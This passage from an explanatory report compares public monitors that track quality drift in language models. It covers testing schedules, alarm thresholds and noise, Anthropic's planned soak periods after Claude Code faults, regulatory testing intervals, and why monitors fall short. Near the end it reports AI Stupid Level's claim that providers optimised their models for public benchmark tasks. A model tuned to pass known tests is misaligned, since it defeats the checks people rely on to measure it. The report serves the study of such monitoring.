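| AI Stupid Level, canary | Hourly | 2 tasks, 2 attempts each | Significant fall of at least 12 points | 50 points in about 4 hours |
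| GardenBench | Daily | About 105 questions | No formal alarm | About 12 points |
| Log-probability tracking | Hourly | 1 query | Large shift between neighbouring days | Token probabilities changing by a factor of 2.7 |
| Border inputs | Daily | 15 queries | Shift lasting at least four days | Changes in word choice, not quality |

LiveNerf and AI Stupid Level both follow the statistical results by repeating fixed tests. AI Stupid Level also combines a fast check for collapses with a slower one that accumulates evidence. The designs depart most from the results in how they handle noise. LiveNerf measures it but waits for the end of a window. AI Stupid Level accumulates evidence daily but uses the same threshold for steady and noisy models. Neither describes extra runs triggered by release notes or complaints, though these would add little expense.

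No public monitor that scores answers can reliably detect a three-point fall within a week. Anthropic may have found a fall of about that size in Claude Code.

### What developers and regulators specify

Developers depend less on a fixed sampling schedule because they know when they make a change. Besides the evaluations and gradual rollouts it promised after the Claude Code faults, Anthropic plans to add "soak periods" to any change that might reduce intelligence. The change would run for a while before wider release so that problems have time to appear. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

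Anthropic does not set a length for the soak period, a number of test tasks or a smallest fall that the evaluations must detect, and whether the new process would have worked depends on these. The original length limit had already passed several weeks of internal testing, and a longer wait would not have helped if the evaluations could not detect the drop. Detecting a three-point fall takes thousands of tasks, so the soak period has to last until enough have accumulated. That may take hours for a popular product and weeks for a small internal trial.

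Official rules give little guidance on how often to test. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, but does not set a testing interval. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, for many years the standard text for American banks, US banking regulators called for a review of each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. A single yearly test has about a 1% chance of falling during a four-day fault. An annual review makes more sense for a credit-scoring model that the bank itself controls than for a language model that a provider can alter at any time.

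### Why monitors fall short of the theory

The most obvious reason is cost, which ended DailyBench. AI Stupid Level pays for most of its runs from subscriptions and investment. In September 2026 it stopped paying for reasoning and tool-use tests of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and invited visitors to fund them with their own API keys. Runs that depend on volunteers will have irregular gaps. Like runs triggered by complaints, they may also cluster when people already suspect a problem.

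Tests also become too easy over time. AI Stupid Level retired eight coding tasks in September 2026 because models were passing them 99% to 100% of the time. That makes sense for a leaderboard, which needs tasks that separate the models, but a task that a model always passes can still reveal a fault if the model starts failing it. Each replacement also restarts the detectors, so they can't raise an alarm for ten days, almost a quarter of the six-week half-life in Vercel's data. A tester who wants both a leaderboard and drift detection could keep a small, permanent set of tasks for drift and update the leaderboard tasks separately.

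Keeping the questions secret also makes a monitor harder for outsiders to check. AI Stupid Level made its tasks private because, it says, providers had optimised their models for the public versions. Outsiders can rebuild its detector from the published constants, but they cannot check the tasks for faulty answer keys the way NinjaHawk checked LiveNerf's public questions. If AI Stupid Level published the results for each question under an anonymous label, outsiders could measure the noise and test other alarm rules without seeing the questions.
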